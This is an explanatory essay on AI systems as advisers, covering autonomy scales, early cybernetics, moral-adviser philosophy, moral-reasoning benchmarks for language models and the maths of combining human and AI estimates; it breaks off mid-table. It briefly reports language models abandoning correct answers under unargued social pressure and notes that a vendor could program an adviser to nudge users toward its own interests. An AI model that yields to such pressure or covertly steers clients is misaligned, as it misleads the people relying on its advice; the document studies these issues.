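# AI systems as advisers to humanity, and whose benefit they serve

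## What it means for an AI system to advise

An AI adviser is a computer system that recommends, predicts or explains while someone else makes the decision. Older examples each do one narrow job. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) lists clinical decision support systems, which help doctors reach a diagnosis, "robo-advisors", which help people plan their finances, and virtual assistants such as Siri and Alexa, which suggest a product or a restaurant. More recently, people have turned to language models, which are neural networks that developers train to continue text and then train further to answer requests. The same language model will comment on a rash or a tenancy agreement, whether the user is a teenager or a government minister.

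Several parties have a stake in any piece of advice. The client is the person or body that receives the advice and decides. A beneficiary is anyone whose interests the advice is meant to serve, and need not be the client. An affected party is anyone whose life the decision changes, whether or not the adviser considers their interests. The developer is the company or body that trains the system and controls how it behaves. When a hospital doctor consults a diagnostic program, the doctor is the client and the patient is the beneficiary. If the doctor then orders an urgent scan, everyone further back in the queue for the scanner waits longer and is an affected party, though the program may have no record of them.

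### From informing to acting

A system can move from advising to deciding in small steps, and engineers began listing those steps long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risks of AI systems, traces the effort to Sheridan and Verplank, who drew up a ten-level scale for operating undersea machinery remotely. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) later offered a general framework for choosing which functions of a system to automate, and how far. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, includes a version of the ten levels. The table applies that version to setting a rent, but its first row is plain facts instead of the standard's "no assistance", and its last row combines the top three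 levels.

| What the system does | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies facts | Lists the rents of similar flats nearby | The landlord |
| Offers the full set of options | Sets out every course open: raise, hold, cut, sell | The landlord |
| Narrows the options to a few | Ranks three possible rents by expected income | The landlord |
| Suggests one option | Recommends a rise of 10 per cent | The landlord |
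| Acts once the client approves | Drafts the notice and sends it when the landlord agrees | The landlord |
| Acts unless the client vetoes in time | Sends the notice on Friday if the landlord has not objected | The system, by default |
| Acts, then informs the client | Sends the notice and reports it | The system |
| Acts, and informs the client only on request, only when it selects to, or never | Changes the rent and may report nothing | The system |

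An AI system is advising if it needs the client's approval to act, and deciding if it acts unless the client vetoes it, because the action then goes ahead even when the client does nothing. The FAA standard is more cautious. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, it tells designers to go no further than having the system suggest a preferred option, even though a system that acted only on approval would still leave the final decision to a human. The standard doesn't argue for this extra caution there, but its advice on training suggests a reason. It warns that users may accept an automated decision without cross-checking it, and approval from such a user adds little protection.

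Advice at the bottom of the scale isn't neutral either. *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans* (Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2019) contrasts the machine as expert, which suggests what to do and why, with the machine as adviser, which helps a person see how to decide, for example by highlighting part of a problem or setting out its trade-offs. Both count as advisers in the wider sense used here. In one experiment, people saw flat pictures of a three-dimensional cloud of points and had to judge whether it hid an X or an O. The program never showed a prediction or a recommendation. After each round it used people's answers to adjust the angle of view, and within five rounds they classified the clouds with complete accuracy. The researchers had designed the task to have one revealing angle, which real problems may lack. Still, controlling what people saw was enough to determine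 what they concluded, and the same control could presumably have kept the shape hidden.

Newer scales cover AI agents, which can take actions such as browsing the web or running code. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. In its running example, a user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model, its tools and the request stay the same across levels, and only who is in charge changes. At the first level, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. At the third, the agent plans and does the research, stopping to ask for the user's preferences and expertise.

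*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues in which the AI is a consultant that takes a substantive role only when a human calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the human, who by the third level advises while the AI leads. Feng and colleagues regard the level of autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a highly capable agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy. Whether developers can keep that choice open as systems improve is disputed.

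### Where the aspiration came from

In 1956 the cyberneticist William Ross Ashby suggested that people could amplify intellectual power as they already amplified physical power. Within a few years, others had worked out what that might involve and what might go wrong.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned that people may be unable to correct a machine in time if it works faster than they can follow. People control a machine by watching what it does and correcting it, but a fast machine may finish before they understand what it is doing. Wiener concluded that they had better be sure at the start that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want. He pointed to checkers programs that could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He also imagined a bottle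 factory running a program for maximum productivity. Its owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

Another of Wiener's comparisons suggests that this argument still partly applies to an adviser, even though nothing happens until a person acts. Slaveholders wanted a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but Wiener thought that nobody could have both completely. He thought a clever Greek philosopher owned by a less intelligent Roman must often have dominated his master's actions. Such a slave had no formal power to decide anything, so any influence he had over his master must have come largely through advice.

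Licklider (1960) had published the hopeful version two months earlier. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* proposed a partnership in which people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers do the routine work in between. His evidence was a record of his own working hours in 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time had gone on preparing to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs, and he admitted that he had too often chosen problems because the clerical work was feasible. He also acknowledged the weakness of relying on a sample of one. He conceded that machines would eventually outdo people at most kinds of thinking, so he did not expect the partnership to last for ever. He adopted an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would do little militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership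 and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, made the client's own understanding part of the goal. He defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, gain an understanding that suits their needs, and derive solutions. He illustrated this with a fictional architect who designs a building on a hillside with the help of a computer "clerk". The architect checks whether sunlight off the windows will blind drivers on the road, and the clerk calculates that one window will reflect strong sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6.30 on midsummer mornings. The drivers are affected parties, and their interests are considered in the design because the architect thought to ask about them.

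Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, came to the subject through ELIZA, his 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by matching keywords and turning people's statements back into questions. He was startled by how deeply users became involved with it. In a 1976 book, he granted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, but held that they "ought not be given such tasks". Even their correct decisions would rest on bases that no human being should accept, he wrote in a passage quoted in *The Limits of Computation*. His argument depends on a distinction, explained in Just Tech's online summary, also titled *Computer Power and Human Reason*, between deciding, which is a computation that a program can perform, and choosing, which is a product of judgement and involves emotions and other things outside mathematics.

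Better performance does not answer this kind of objection. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, reviewed Weizenbaum's book and saw no reason to rule out psychotherapy by machine if it cured people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) replied that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that a machine's patients would come to see themselves as mere objects. He presented this as a belief and a fear, and gave no measurements. When a machine advises rather than judges, a person remains answerable for the verdict. This meets part of Weizenbaum's complaint, provided the person can give reasons for the verdict other than the machine's recommendation.

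### How a language model becomes an adviser

A language model learns to advise in stages. The developer first collects an enormous body of text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far, and the training program adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. After many repetitions, the network can continue almost any text, but it is still a poor adviser. Given a question about rent, it may continue with another question, as on a web forum, or with an advertisement for a flat.

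Training on human ratings turns it into something that answers. Typically the developer first has the model imitate good answers that people have written. Then the model produces two answers to the same request and a rater picks the better one. From many such choices the developer trains a second network, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. A common assumption is that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

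1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

so that equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of two points means about 88 per cent. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The rater judges an answer as it reads on the day, and does not find out what happened to anyone who followed it. In mathematics and programming an automatic check can often replace the rater. Few requests for advice come with an answer key.

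The developer's written rules also shape the advice an AI system gives. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, publish long documents on how their models should behave, including whose instructions take priority when they conflict and what loyalty the model owes each party. Developers can train a model to follow such rules by having another model grade its answers against them.

The influences described so far change the network itself, while the remaining ones arrive as text when the model is used. A business that builds a product on the model writes standing instructions, which the model receives before the conversation starts and which the user normally does not see. (The industry calls this business the operator, but Feng and colleagues use the word in a different sense.) The user's question follows, along with any documents or search results that the product adds, and the model generates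 its answer from all of this text, one token at a time.

When a landlord types a question into a property company's chat window, the raters, the developer and the property company have therefore all influenced the answer. Their interests may differ from the landlord's. Erler and Müller point out that a company selling an adviser could program it to nudge users towards choices that favour the company or its business partners.

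### Better decisions, and for whom

Suppose the landlord has 20 flats, each renting for $1,200 a month, and the advice is honest and very good. The system compares local rents, recommends charging $1,320, and predicts that two tenants will leave and their flats will each be empty for a month. The landlord follows the recommendation, and the prediction proves right. Over the year the landlord's income rises from $288,000 to $314,160, a gain of $26,160. But the 18 households that stay pay $1,440 more each, or $25,920 in total, which is nearly the whole gain, and two households have had to move. The landlord is the client and the only beneficiary. A housing charity with the same flats could ask the same system the same question on its tenants' behalf, and the same forecast would then be a reason not to raise the rent.

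The notation of Hilgard and colleagues helps to separate how good advice is from whom it benefits. Let x be the situation, γ(x) the advice about it, and h the way the client turns advice into action. The client then does h(γ(x)), and a loss function ℓ measures how bad that action is in situation x. Good advice lowers the average of ℓ(x, h(γ(x))) across the situations that come up, which depends on both the advice and how the client uses it. Whose losses ℓ includes is a separate question that more accurate advice doesn't settle. In one of their examples, a lender approves or refuses loans, and the loss depends on whether the borrower repays. The harm a refusal does to the applicant would count only if someone included it in ℓ.

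Moral philosophers have asked what an ideal adviser would recommend, which bears on what belongs in ℓ. Psychologists and computer scientists study h by giving people AI advice and recording whether they do better with it than the person or the system does alone. Advice can also change the client's beliefs or values, and so affect later decisions. Lawyers and economists look for conflicts of interest among the client, the developer and everyone else. Developers who train a system on many people's preferences need a rule for combining preferences that conflict, and must first decide whose welfare counts, including whether to count animals and people not yet born. It is also unclear, as Licklider already recognized, how long a more capable system will remain an adviser. These problems become harder when the client is a government, because its decisions bind people who never asked for the advice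 and may never see it.

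## What philosophers have asked of an ideal moral adviser

Judging advice requires a standard, and moral philosophers have often supplied one by imagining a judge without human failings. Kawall notes that commentators have read David Hume and Adam Smith this way. R. M. Hare calls such a judge an "archangel". Roderick Firth gave the best-known version in 1952. On his account, calling an act wrong means that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, such as with disapproval.

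Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, list the traits that make Firth's observer ideal. The observer knows every non-ethical fact and is "omnipercipient", meaning it can imagine and use all those facts at once. It is disinterested, so it gives nobody special treatment just for being who they are, and dispassionate, so emotions do not distort its judgement. It is also consistent, and otherwise a normal person. The restriction to non-ethical facts keeps the theory from being circular, because nobody could explain wrongness by appealing to an observer who already knew which acts were wrong.

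A doctor who orders an urgent scan delays everyone further back in the queue. Firth's observer would know each waiting patient's condition, imagine all the delays together, and give the patient in the consulting room no extra weight for being there. No doctor can do this, and Harrison objected in 1956 that nothing fits Firth's description. A theory about the meaning of "wrong" may still be correct if no such observer exists, but a nonexistent observer can't advise a client.

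### The fully informed self

Other philosophers have used a similar idealization to explain what is good for a particular person. Defining a person's good as whatever they would want if they knew all the facts works in some cases but not others. It explains why drinking a glass of bleach would be bad for a man who wants to drink it because he thinks it is water. But it may be good for a woman to look up the times of a film, even though a version of her who knew everything would not want to, because she would already know them.

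In 1986 Peter Railton avoided this problem by making the informed self an adviser. He proposed that a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he saw his present situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. The informed woman knows that her actual self doesn't know the film times, so she wants her actual self to look them up. Loeb (1995) explains that such theories attract people because we feel that our motives make us individuals in a way that our knowledge does not, so we can imagine perfecting what we know while leaving what we care about intact. He still thinks the theories are untenable.

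Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the approach unworkable. A LessWrong post co-written by the pseudonymous contributor crazy88 sets out four of his objections. One is that a person's outlook changes over time, so there will be many informed selves, and they may disagree. Two others rest on the claim that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can spoil a person's ability to judge another. The adviser would therefore have to live each life, forget it, live the next, and then recover all the memories. But remembering a life from a changed outlook may be very different from living it, and the process might drive the adviser mad. Sobel also suspected that an adviser accustomed to perfection might look at the limited life of its actual self and conclude that death would be better.

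Connie Rosati added two arguments in 1995, which Norlin (1995) reviewed. The first concerns a man who freely tells his friends their faults. His ideal adviser needs empathy to grasp how much this hurts them. But if the man has no empathy, he may not care what an empathetic adviser wants for him, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order the pie that a chocolate-loving self would choose. Her second argument is that a fair comparison between different lives may be impossible. Suppose a woman can either cultivate her sympathy for other people or live in "resolute obtuseness", and her choice will determine which sensibilities she has. To appreciate both lives fully, an adviser would have to adapt so completely to each that it had no personality left with which to prefer either.

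Norlin replied that Rosati had shown the ideal adviser to be puzzling, not impossible. He also pointed out that her arguments do not refute a more modest theory, that a person's good depends on what she would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing. The LessWrong post suggests a different repair in discussing coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to guide AI by what humanity would want if it were better informed. The repair is to simulate many versions of a person, each developed along a different path, and let them vote and trade as a parliament. The versions could then reach a decision together without amnesia. The post acknowledges that no member will have lived all the lives, so each may misjudge the ones it hasn't lived.

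Norlin's modest version is the more useful target for anyone building an adviser, because most requests for advice do not involve comparing all possible lives. The man, for example, only needs to be told that the glass contains bleach. The objections still apply when a decision will change what the client cares about, such as whether to have a child or enter a monastery. An adviser can report how people felt after making each choice, but the choice changed those people too, so their satisfaction may not show whether the client, as she is now, has reason to do the same.

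### An adviser that starts from the client's principles

Giubilini and Savulescu turned Firth's observer into a design for software, which they call an artificial moral advisor. The user supplies the moral criteria. The system gathers the facts relevant to those criteria, works out how well each option meets the criteria, and recommends the best option or ranks them all. They keep Firth's demands for consistency and freedom from emotion but drop his idea of a single standpoint for everyone. Every recommendation has the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do this".

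Giubilini and Savulescu give the example of choosing a restaurant. Suppose the client cares about animal welfare and fair pay for staff. The system finds a vegan café that scores 10 out of 10 for animals and 4 for pay, and a bistro serving free-range meat that scores 6 and 9. (The scores are invented for illustration.) If the client gives animals 70 per cent of the weight, the café scores higher, by 8.2 to 6.9. If she weights the two equally, the bistro scores higher, by 7.5 to 7. The recommendation changes when the weight on animals passes about 56 per cent, and few people could say whether the weight they give animals is above or below that. Giubilini and Savulescu expect many users to have no explicit moral theory, so they suggest that the system question them about cases, remember the answers and infer a set of rules, which would make the client's principles partly the system's reconstruction.

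The user can also revise her principles after seeing where they lead. In another of Giubilini and Savulescu's examples, a user who wants to do as much good as possible learns that she should give half her income to charity. She might decide to give a third instead, or conclude that she doesn't hold such a demanding theory. They think this helps her move towards what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts principles and judgements about cases until they fit together.

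The system would help users act on bad principles as efficiently as on good ones, and Giubilini and Savulescu admit that the prompt to reflect improves only people who already have some commitment to being moral. They therefore add "moral filters", chosen with the help of moral experts, which would, for example, stop the system from advising anyone to kill or steal. They accept that the filters will sometimes block the right answer, as when killing is the only way to defend others, but think such cases are rare enough for the user to handle alone.

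The filters work less well on ordinary selfishness. A man might ask how to leave the care of his elderly mother entirely to his sister, and give his own free time as the only value that counts. He proposes no crime, and the system can produce a competent plan. A filter strict enough to stop him would have to include a view of what adult children owe their parents and each other, and the system would then be advising him by the filter writers' principles instead of his own. The plan affects his sister, but in this design her interests count only if he or the filter writers included them.

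*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) also starts from Firth but takes its values from the public. It describes a transplant surgeon woken at 3 a.m. who had a few minutes to decide which patient would get a dead donor's kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read the charts and presumably liked some patients more than others. The paper proposes surveying people about which features of patients matter morally, then using machine learning to predict what people would judge if they were informed, rational and impartial. This design treats prejudice as an error, as most people already do when judging their opponents, and it would not help a selfish surgeon favour his friends. But the surveys also found disagreement that more information may not remove. Many respondents wanted transplant centres to consider a patient's dependants or record of violent crime, which most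 kidney exchanges do not.

### Answers, questions and moral deference

Some philosophers object to following a moral adviser's recommendations even when they are right. They think something is wrong with moral deference, which means accepting a moral conclusion because an adviser states it, without grasping the reasons oneself. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) illustrates the difference between deferring and seeing for oneself. Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, or he can point at the window so that she sees the rain. She learns that it is raining either way, but her belief depends on his being trustworthy only if he tells her.

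Landes and colleagues draw on several philosophers for the case against deference. Alison Hills argues that a person can acquire knowledge from an authority but must form understanding herself. Someone who has only been told that stealing from a friend is wrong cannot justify this to others, and may not know what to think about a slightly different case. Robert Howell's argument is about moral worth. Someone who becomes vegan solely because a philosopher friend said they should may be doing the right thing, but not because they appreciate what is wrong with eating meat. Iskra Fileva argues that people owe it to their community to use their own moral judgement, since those who always defer leave others to catch the authority's mistakes.

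Giubilini and Savulescu reply that everyone already seeks guidance by asking what someone they admire would do. If deferring to a wise friend is acceptable, they see no reason to refuse a better-informed adviser. They borrow an example from Peter Singer, who wondered whether it was right to eat meat and listed what he would need to know: how much animals suffer, how farmers rear them, and how a vegetarian diet affects human health. Most of these questions are factual, and hardly anyone objects to deferring to experts about facts.

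The reply shows that deference is normal, but a friend differs from a machine in ways that matter. The client has watched the friend live by her judgements and can ask why she holds them. I think a stronger reply would consider who gains and who loses from deference. Any loss of understanding or moral worth falls on the client, but the benefit of the right decision often goes to someone else. If a landlord drops an unfair eviction on a system's advice, the tenant keeps her home whether or not the landlord understands why it was unfair. This reply doesn't answer Fileva, because her worry also concerns the people affected. If millions of clients defer to the same few models, they will share those models' mistakes, and fewer people will be able to notice them.

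Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers responded to the problem by proposing a Socratic adviser, which questions users and leaves the conclusion to them. Landes and colleagues endorse it as an "inspiration machine", in contrast to an "authority machine" that issues directives. An authority machine would tell a diner to order the vegan pizza instead of the steak, while an inspiration machine might ask why someone would choose the pizza, or point out that the diner's reasoning follows a known philosophical doctrine. They place Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser among the authority machines because they think users who have entered their own values will tend to accept its answers and stop thinking. They also argue that if the system became unavailable, people who had only followed its advice would be no better at making moral decisions than before, and possibly worse, much as drivers who rely on satellite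 navigation lose some of their sense of direction.

This verdict depends heavily on Landes and colleagues' aim. They count something as moral enhancement only if it improves a person's motives, and by that measure a correct answer achieves little on its own. The surgeon at 3 a.m. has a different aim, and a patient could lose the kidney while the surgeon works through a series of searching questions. Someone deciding over several months whether to give up meat has time for the questions and more to gain from them.

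An adviser that only asks questions also influences its client. Landes and colleagues grant that "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" can be an instruction in disguise. In the experiment by Hilgard and colleagues, a program that never made a recommendation still determined what people concluded by choosing the angle from which they saw the evidence. A Socratic adviser chooses the questions, and its client may find that influence harder to spot than a plain recommendation. Experiments on users' moral views can test this concern.

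Such an adviser also has to be credible enough for people to take the trouble to answer its questions. Landes and colleagues imagine Sonja, a biologist, whose colleague always jokes that she has got her statistics wrong. She laughs and forgets it. When another colleague, who is trained in statistics, asks whether she ran the right tests, she goes back and checks. A machine needs some of the second colleague's credibility for its questions to make people think, but if it has too much, users will treat its questions as answers.

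### Whether moral advice can be correct

On almost any view of ethics, advice of the form "if these are your principles, do this" is correct if the facts are right and the conclusion follows. Philosophers disagree about whether, and in what sense, advice can be correct when it says only "do this".

Moral realists hold that there are moral facts that do not depend on anyone's opinion. If so, an adviser could be right or wrong about what a client ought to do regardless of how many people agreed with it. Putting advice in conditional form then offers little protection, because an adviser that reasons perfectly from a false principle can recommend something terrible. Realism also makes an adviser's reliability hard to establish. A landlord can wait to see whether two tenants leave as forecast, but no later event will show whether the rent was fair.

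Firth's theory likewise gives everyone the same answer, since the ideal observer's reaction does not depend on who is asking. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends the theory by arguing that it can account for real moral disagreement. On this theory, two people who disagree about eating meat disagree about how the same observer would react, so at least one of them is mistaken.

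For relativists, moral claims are true relative to the code of a culture or group. An adviser could correctly tell one client that eating meat is wrong and another that it is permissible, though it could still get the code or the facts wrong. Someone also has to decide whether the relevant code is the client's own or the community's. Giubilini and Savulescu would use the client's code, subject to the community's minimum standards. They note that a relativist can consistently regard some moral systems as better than others. They reject relativism themselves, and see an adviser that works from each user's values as a practical first step towards something more objective.

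Expressivists think that moral sentences express attitudes, such as approval, rather than describe facts. If a system has no attitudes, its "you ought to" expresses none, and is at most a prediction of what the client would approve of or an invitation to approve. Giubilini and Savulescu concede that on views like this their adviser cannot replace the emotion needed to endorse its advice. Some expressivists still call moral claims true, meaning that they endorse them. A client could call the advice correct in that sense once she endorsed it.

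Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg point out that most people, including many who deny that there are objective moral facts, agree that moral judgements should not rest on ignorance, confusion or bias. People who disagree about whether such facts exist could therefore all accept an adviser that removed these errors. Removing them would resolve many disputes about which charity to support, but would help less when two people know the same facts about farming and still disagree about whether an animal's pain matters as much as a person's.

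### How language models do on moral tests

Researchers who test language models distinguish moral performance from moral competence. A model shows performance when it gives acceptable answers, and competence when it bases those answers on the considerations that make them acceptable. Recent results on competence are mixed, partly because the tests measure different abilities.

The most favourable results concern how well models notice what matters in a moral dilemma. MoReBench (Chiu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 dilemmas, with checklists by philosophers of what a good analysis should include. Models' ordinary answers scored unimpressively. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), Zhu and Lazar considered this test unfair because a good answer need not mention everything, so they asked models to write checklists too. On a sample of 100 cases, checklists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4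 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 83.6 to 89.0 per cent of the philosophers' points, compared with 68.2 to 71.9 per cent for their ordinary answers. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 per cent of the human checklists broke MoReBench's rule about generality, and that rewriting them to comply raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

The same experiment included four much smaller models, whose lists covered 81.2 to 86.2 per cent. One of them, with only 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. The small models' ordinary answers covered only 53.5 to 58.4 per cent. Since small models can list the considerations nearly as well as the best ones, listing them is probably the easy part. Zhu and Lazar distinguish it from organizing the considerations into a reasonable answer. Listing would still be useful in a Socratic adviser, which mainly has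 to raise points that the client has missed.

Weighing considerations against each other is harder to test, because reasonable people weigh them differently. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked only whether models had a ranking, without choosing a correct one. If a model judges disloyalty worse than unfairness, and unfairness worse than sacrilege, it should judge disloyalty worse than sacrilege. Economists and psychologists call this transitivity. A model whose judgments form a cycle cannot be ranking the violations by how wrong they are.

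Wasson and colleagues used one-sentence descriptions of violations of seven principles: authority, fairness, liberty, loyalty, sanctity, care for people's feelings and care for their physical safety. They compared all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and showed each pair in both orders, giving 12 sets of choices for each of five models. They asked each model which act was morally worse and recorded the probability it gave to each answer before it wrote anything.

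In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more probable choices fitted a single ranking. Random choices would do so only about once in 416 sets, because there are 2,097,152 possible patterns of choice across 21 pairs and only 5,040 ways to rank seven items. But the rankings were weak. Only eight sets still fitted a single ranking when the researchers required the model to give every choice in it a probability of at least 90 per cent, and six of those eight came from GPT-5.2.

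The rankings also depended on the order within each pair, which has no moral relevance. Reversing it changed the ranking, or the pattern of inconsistencies, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, Grok went from treating physical harm as the worst violation to treating it as the second least bad. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to share a sensible hierarchy, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the separate sets. A test that reports only averages can therefore make a model appear to have settled values that no user would encounter in a conversation.

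Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that humans also show order effects in moral judgement, and they leave open whether the effects are larger in models. They also had to switch off the models' ability to reason before answering, because their method uses the first word of the reply. Reasoning might produce steadier rankings, so the results apply most directly to answers given without it.

Social pressure also makes models' answers unstable. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) asked nine models two-option questions about facts and morals, then claimed, without giving reasons, that experts or most people favoured one option. Under the strongest wording, the models corrected 40.2 per cent of their wrong factual answers when pushed towards the right one, and abandoned 31.8 per cent of their right answers when pushed towards the wrong one. On moral questions, the figures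 were 36.8 and 37.1 per cent. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can partly tell good pressure from bad on factual questions, but not on moral ones.

The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Before any pressure, the models agreed with the benchmark's moral answers 50.3 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, its "right" and "wrong" answers are in effect random halves of the questions, so we would expect it to switch from both at equal rates. The models may be poor moral judges, or the two-option format may have suited them badly, and we cannot tell which from the equal rates.

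On average, the nine models dropped more than a third of their moral answers without hearing an argument, though GPT-4o dropped only 13.1 per cent of its benchmark-matching answers and GPT-4o-mini dropped 68.2 per cent. Asking the models to reason briefly first made them yield more to both good and bad pressure, and telling them to ignore outside opinion made them yield less to both. All nine are much less capable than the strongest models of late 2026, which may be steadier.

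This instability matters less when the client provides the weights, as in Giubilini and Savulescu's design, because the model then mostly needs to find the facts and calculate. If she asks only which restaurant is more ethical, the model has to weigh animal welfare against wages itself, and its answer might depend on whether she lists the café or the bistro first. She can check by asking again in a new conversation with the order reversed. If the recommendation changes, the model has no stable judgment for her to defer to, and she will have to choose the weights herself.

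## How AI advice combines with human judgement

People who take advice from an AI system but make the final decision themselves usually expect their own judgement to add something to the AI's. When it does, so that a human with AI advice does better than both the human alone and the AI alone, researchers call this complementarity. Augmentation is easier to achieve, because it only requires the human with AI advice to do better than the human alone. Someone who gets augmentation without complementarity would have done better by copying the AI's answer.

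### Combining two estimates

Suppose a hospital manager and an AI system each estimate how long an operation will take, so that she can book the theatre. Both estimates are unbiased, meaning that neither is too long or too short on average, but her errors have a spread (standard deviation) of h = 10 minutes and the AI's have a spread of a = 5 minutes. The correlation between their errors, r, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall in proportion.

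If she gives the AI's estimate a weight of w and her own a weight of 1 − w, the average squared error of the blend is

w²a² + (1 − w)²h² + 2w(1 − w)rha

Bates and Granger proposed in 1969 to choose the weight that makes this as small as possible, as *Forecast combinations* (2022) recounts. The best weight on the AI is

(h² − rha) / (h² + a² − 2rha)

When r = 0, this comes to 0.8, and the spread of the errors falls to 4.47 minutes. This is complementarity, though the spread is only about half a minute smaller than the AI's alone. If she weights the two estimates equally, the spread is 5.59 minutes, which is worse than the AI alone.

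Many people give advice less weight than that. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) asked people to predict whether defendants released before trial would break the terms of their release. When people made their own prediction first and then always saw an algorithm's, the measured influence of the advice was 0.32. A manager who gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.3 gets an error of 7.16 minutes. This is better than her own error of 10 minutes, but it is only about half of the improvement available.

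Her own estimate should get a positive weight only if r is below a/h, which here is 0.5. At exactly 0.5, the best weight on the AI is 1 and her estimate adds nothing. She still knows something about operations, but the gap between her estimate and the AI's no longer helps predict whether the AI's is too high or too low. Above 0.5, the best weight on the AI is more than 1, so she should start from its estimate and move away from her own. This could work in principle, but it requires a precise value of r, and hardly anyone takes advice that way.

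In practice, the correlation between AI and human errors varies widely. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-5 models with forecasts by people. When both predicted the results of 43 social science survey experiments, their errors had a correlation of 0.22. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, the correlation was 0.96. The second figure calls for caution because the human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.51, about twice the 0.25 that always answering 50 per cent would give on yes-or-no questions.

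Byun and Wilder also tried prompts meant to make the model's mistakes differ from people's. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and task turned a positive correlation negative. In that case, they told the model to reason as a contrarian about the survey experiments, and r fell to −0.34. This prompt made the model's own forecasts less accurate, raising their mean squared error from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but it slightly improved the forecasts made by combining them with the human ones. The combined forecasts had an error of 0.00490, compared with 0.00510 under the ordinary prompt and 0.00524 for the human forecasts alone after statistical adjustment.

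### Shared evidence and fixed rules

A doctor reads a blood test and concludes that her patient probably has an infection. An AI system that has analysed the same test agrees, and she becomes more confident, although its opinion rests largely on evidence she has already used. She has treated the AI's recommendation as independent of her own information when the two overlap, a mistake economists call correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies this mistake.

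The theatre manager makes the same mistake if she assumes that r is 0 and always gives the AI a weight of 0.8. Her average squared error is then 20 + 16r, which exceeds the AI's 25 when r is above about 0.31. At r = 0.5 her error is 5.29 minutes, so she would have done better to copy the AI, whose error is 5 minutes. If the roles are reversed, so that her error is 5 minutes and the AI's is 10, she will give its advice a weight of 0.2. At r = 0.5 the advice then increases her error from 5 minutes to 5.29, even though it is honest and informative.

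Amin and colleagues split the effect of advice into the value of the information the AI adds to the human's and a penalty for using the advice badly. Advice does harm when the penalty is larger. In their model, the effect of improving the AI depends on how much of its information the human already has. With little overlap, advice helps at first, and later the AI does better alone. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the human worse, a stronger one helps, and an even stronger one should decide alone. With high overlap, advice is never the best arrangement, and the best choice switches directly from the human alone to the AI alone. In all three cases the AI eventually does better without the human. This result assumes that people never learn to use the AI's advice better, and some of the experiments described below suggest that they do learn.

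A client who doesn't know r has almost no safe rule for combining the human's and the AI's judgements on yes-or-no questions. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) proved that any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a decision will sometimes be less accurate than both the human and the AI, unless it essentially always follows the same one. They assume that both give calibrated probabilities, so that of all the cases to which either assigns a 70 per cent chance of "yes", 70 per cent turn out to be "yes".

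An invented group of 20 patients shows how this can happen.

| Doctor's probability of disease | AI's probability of disease | Patients | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 9 | 9 |
| 90% | 40% | 1 | 0 |
| 40% | 90% | 1 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 9 | 4 |

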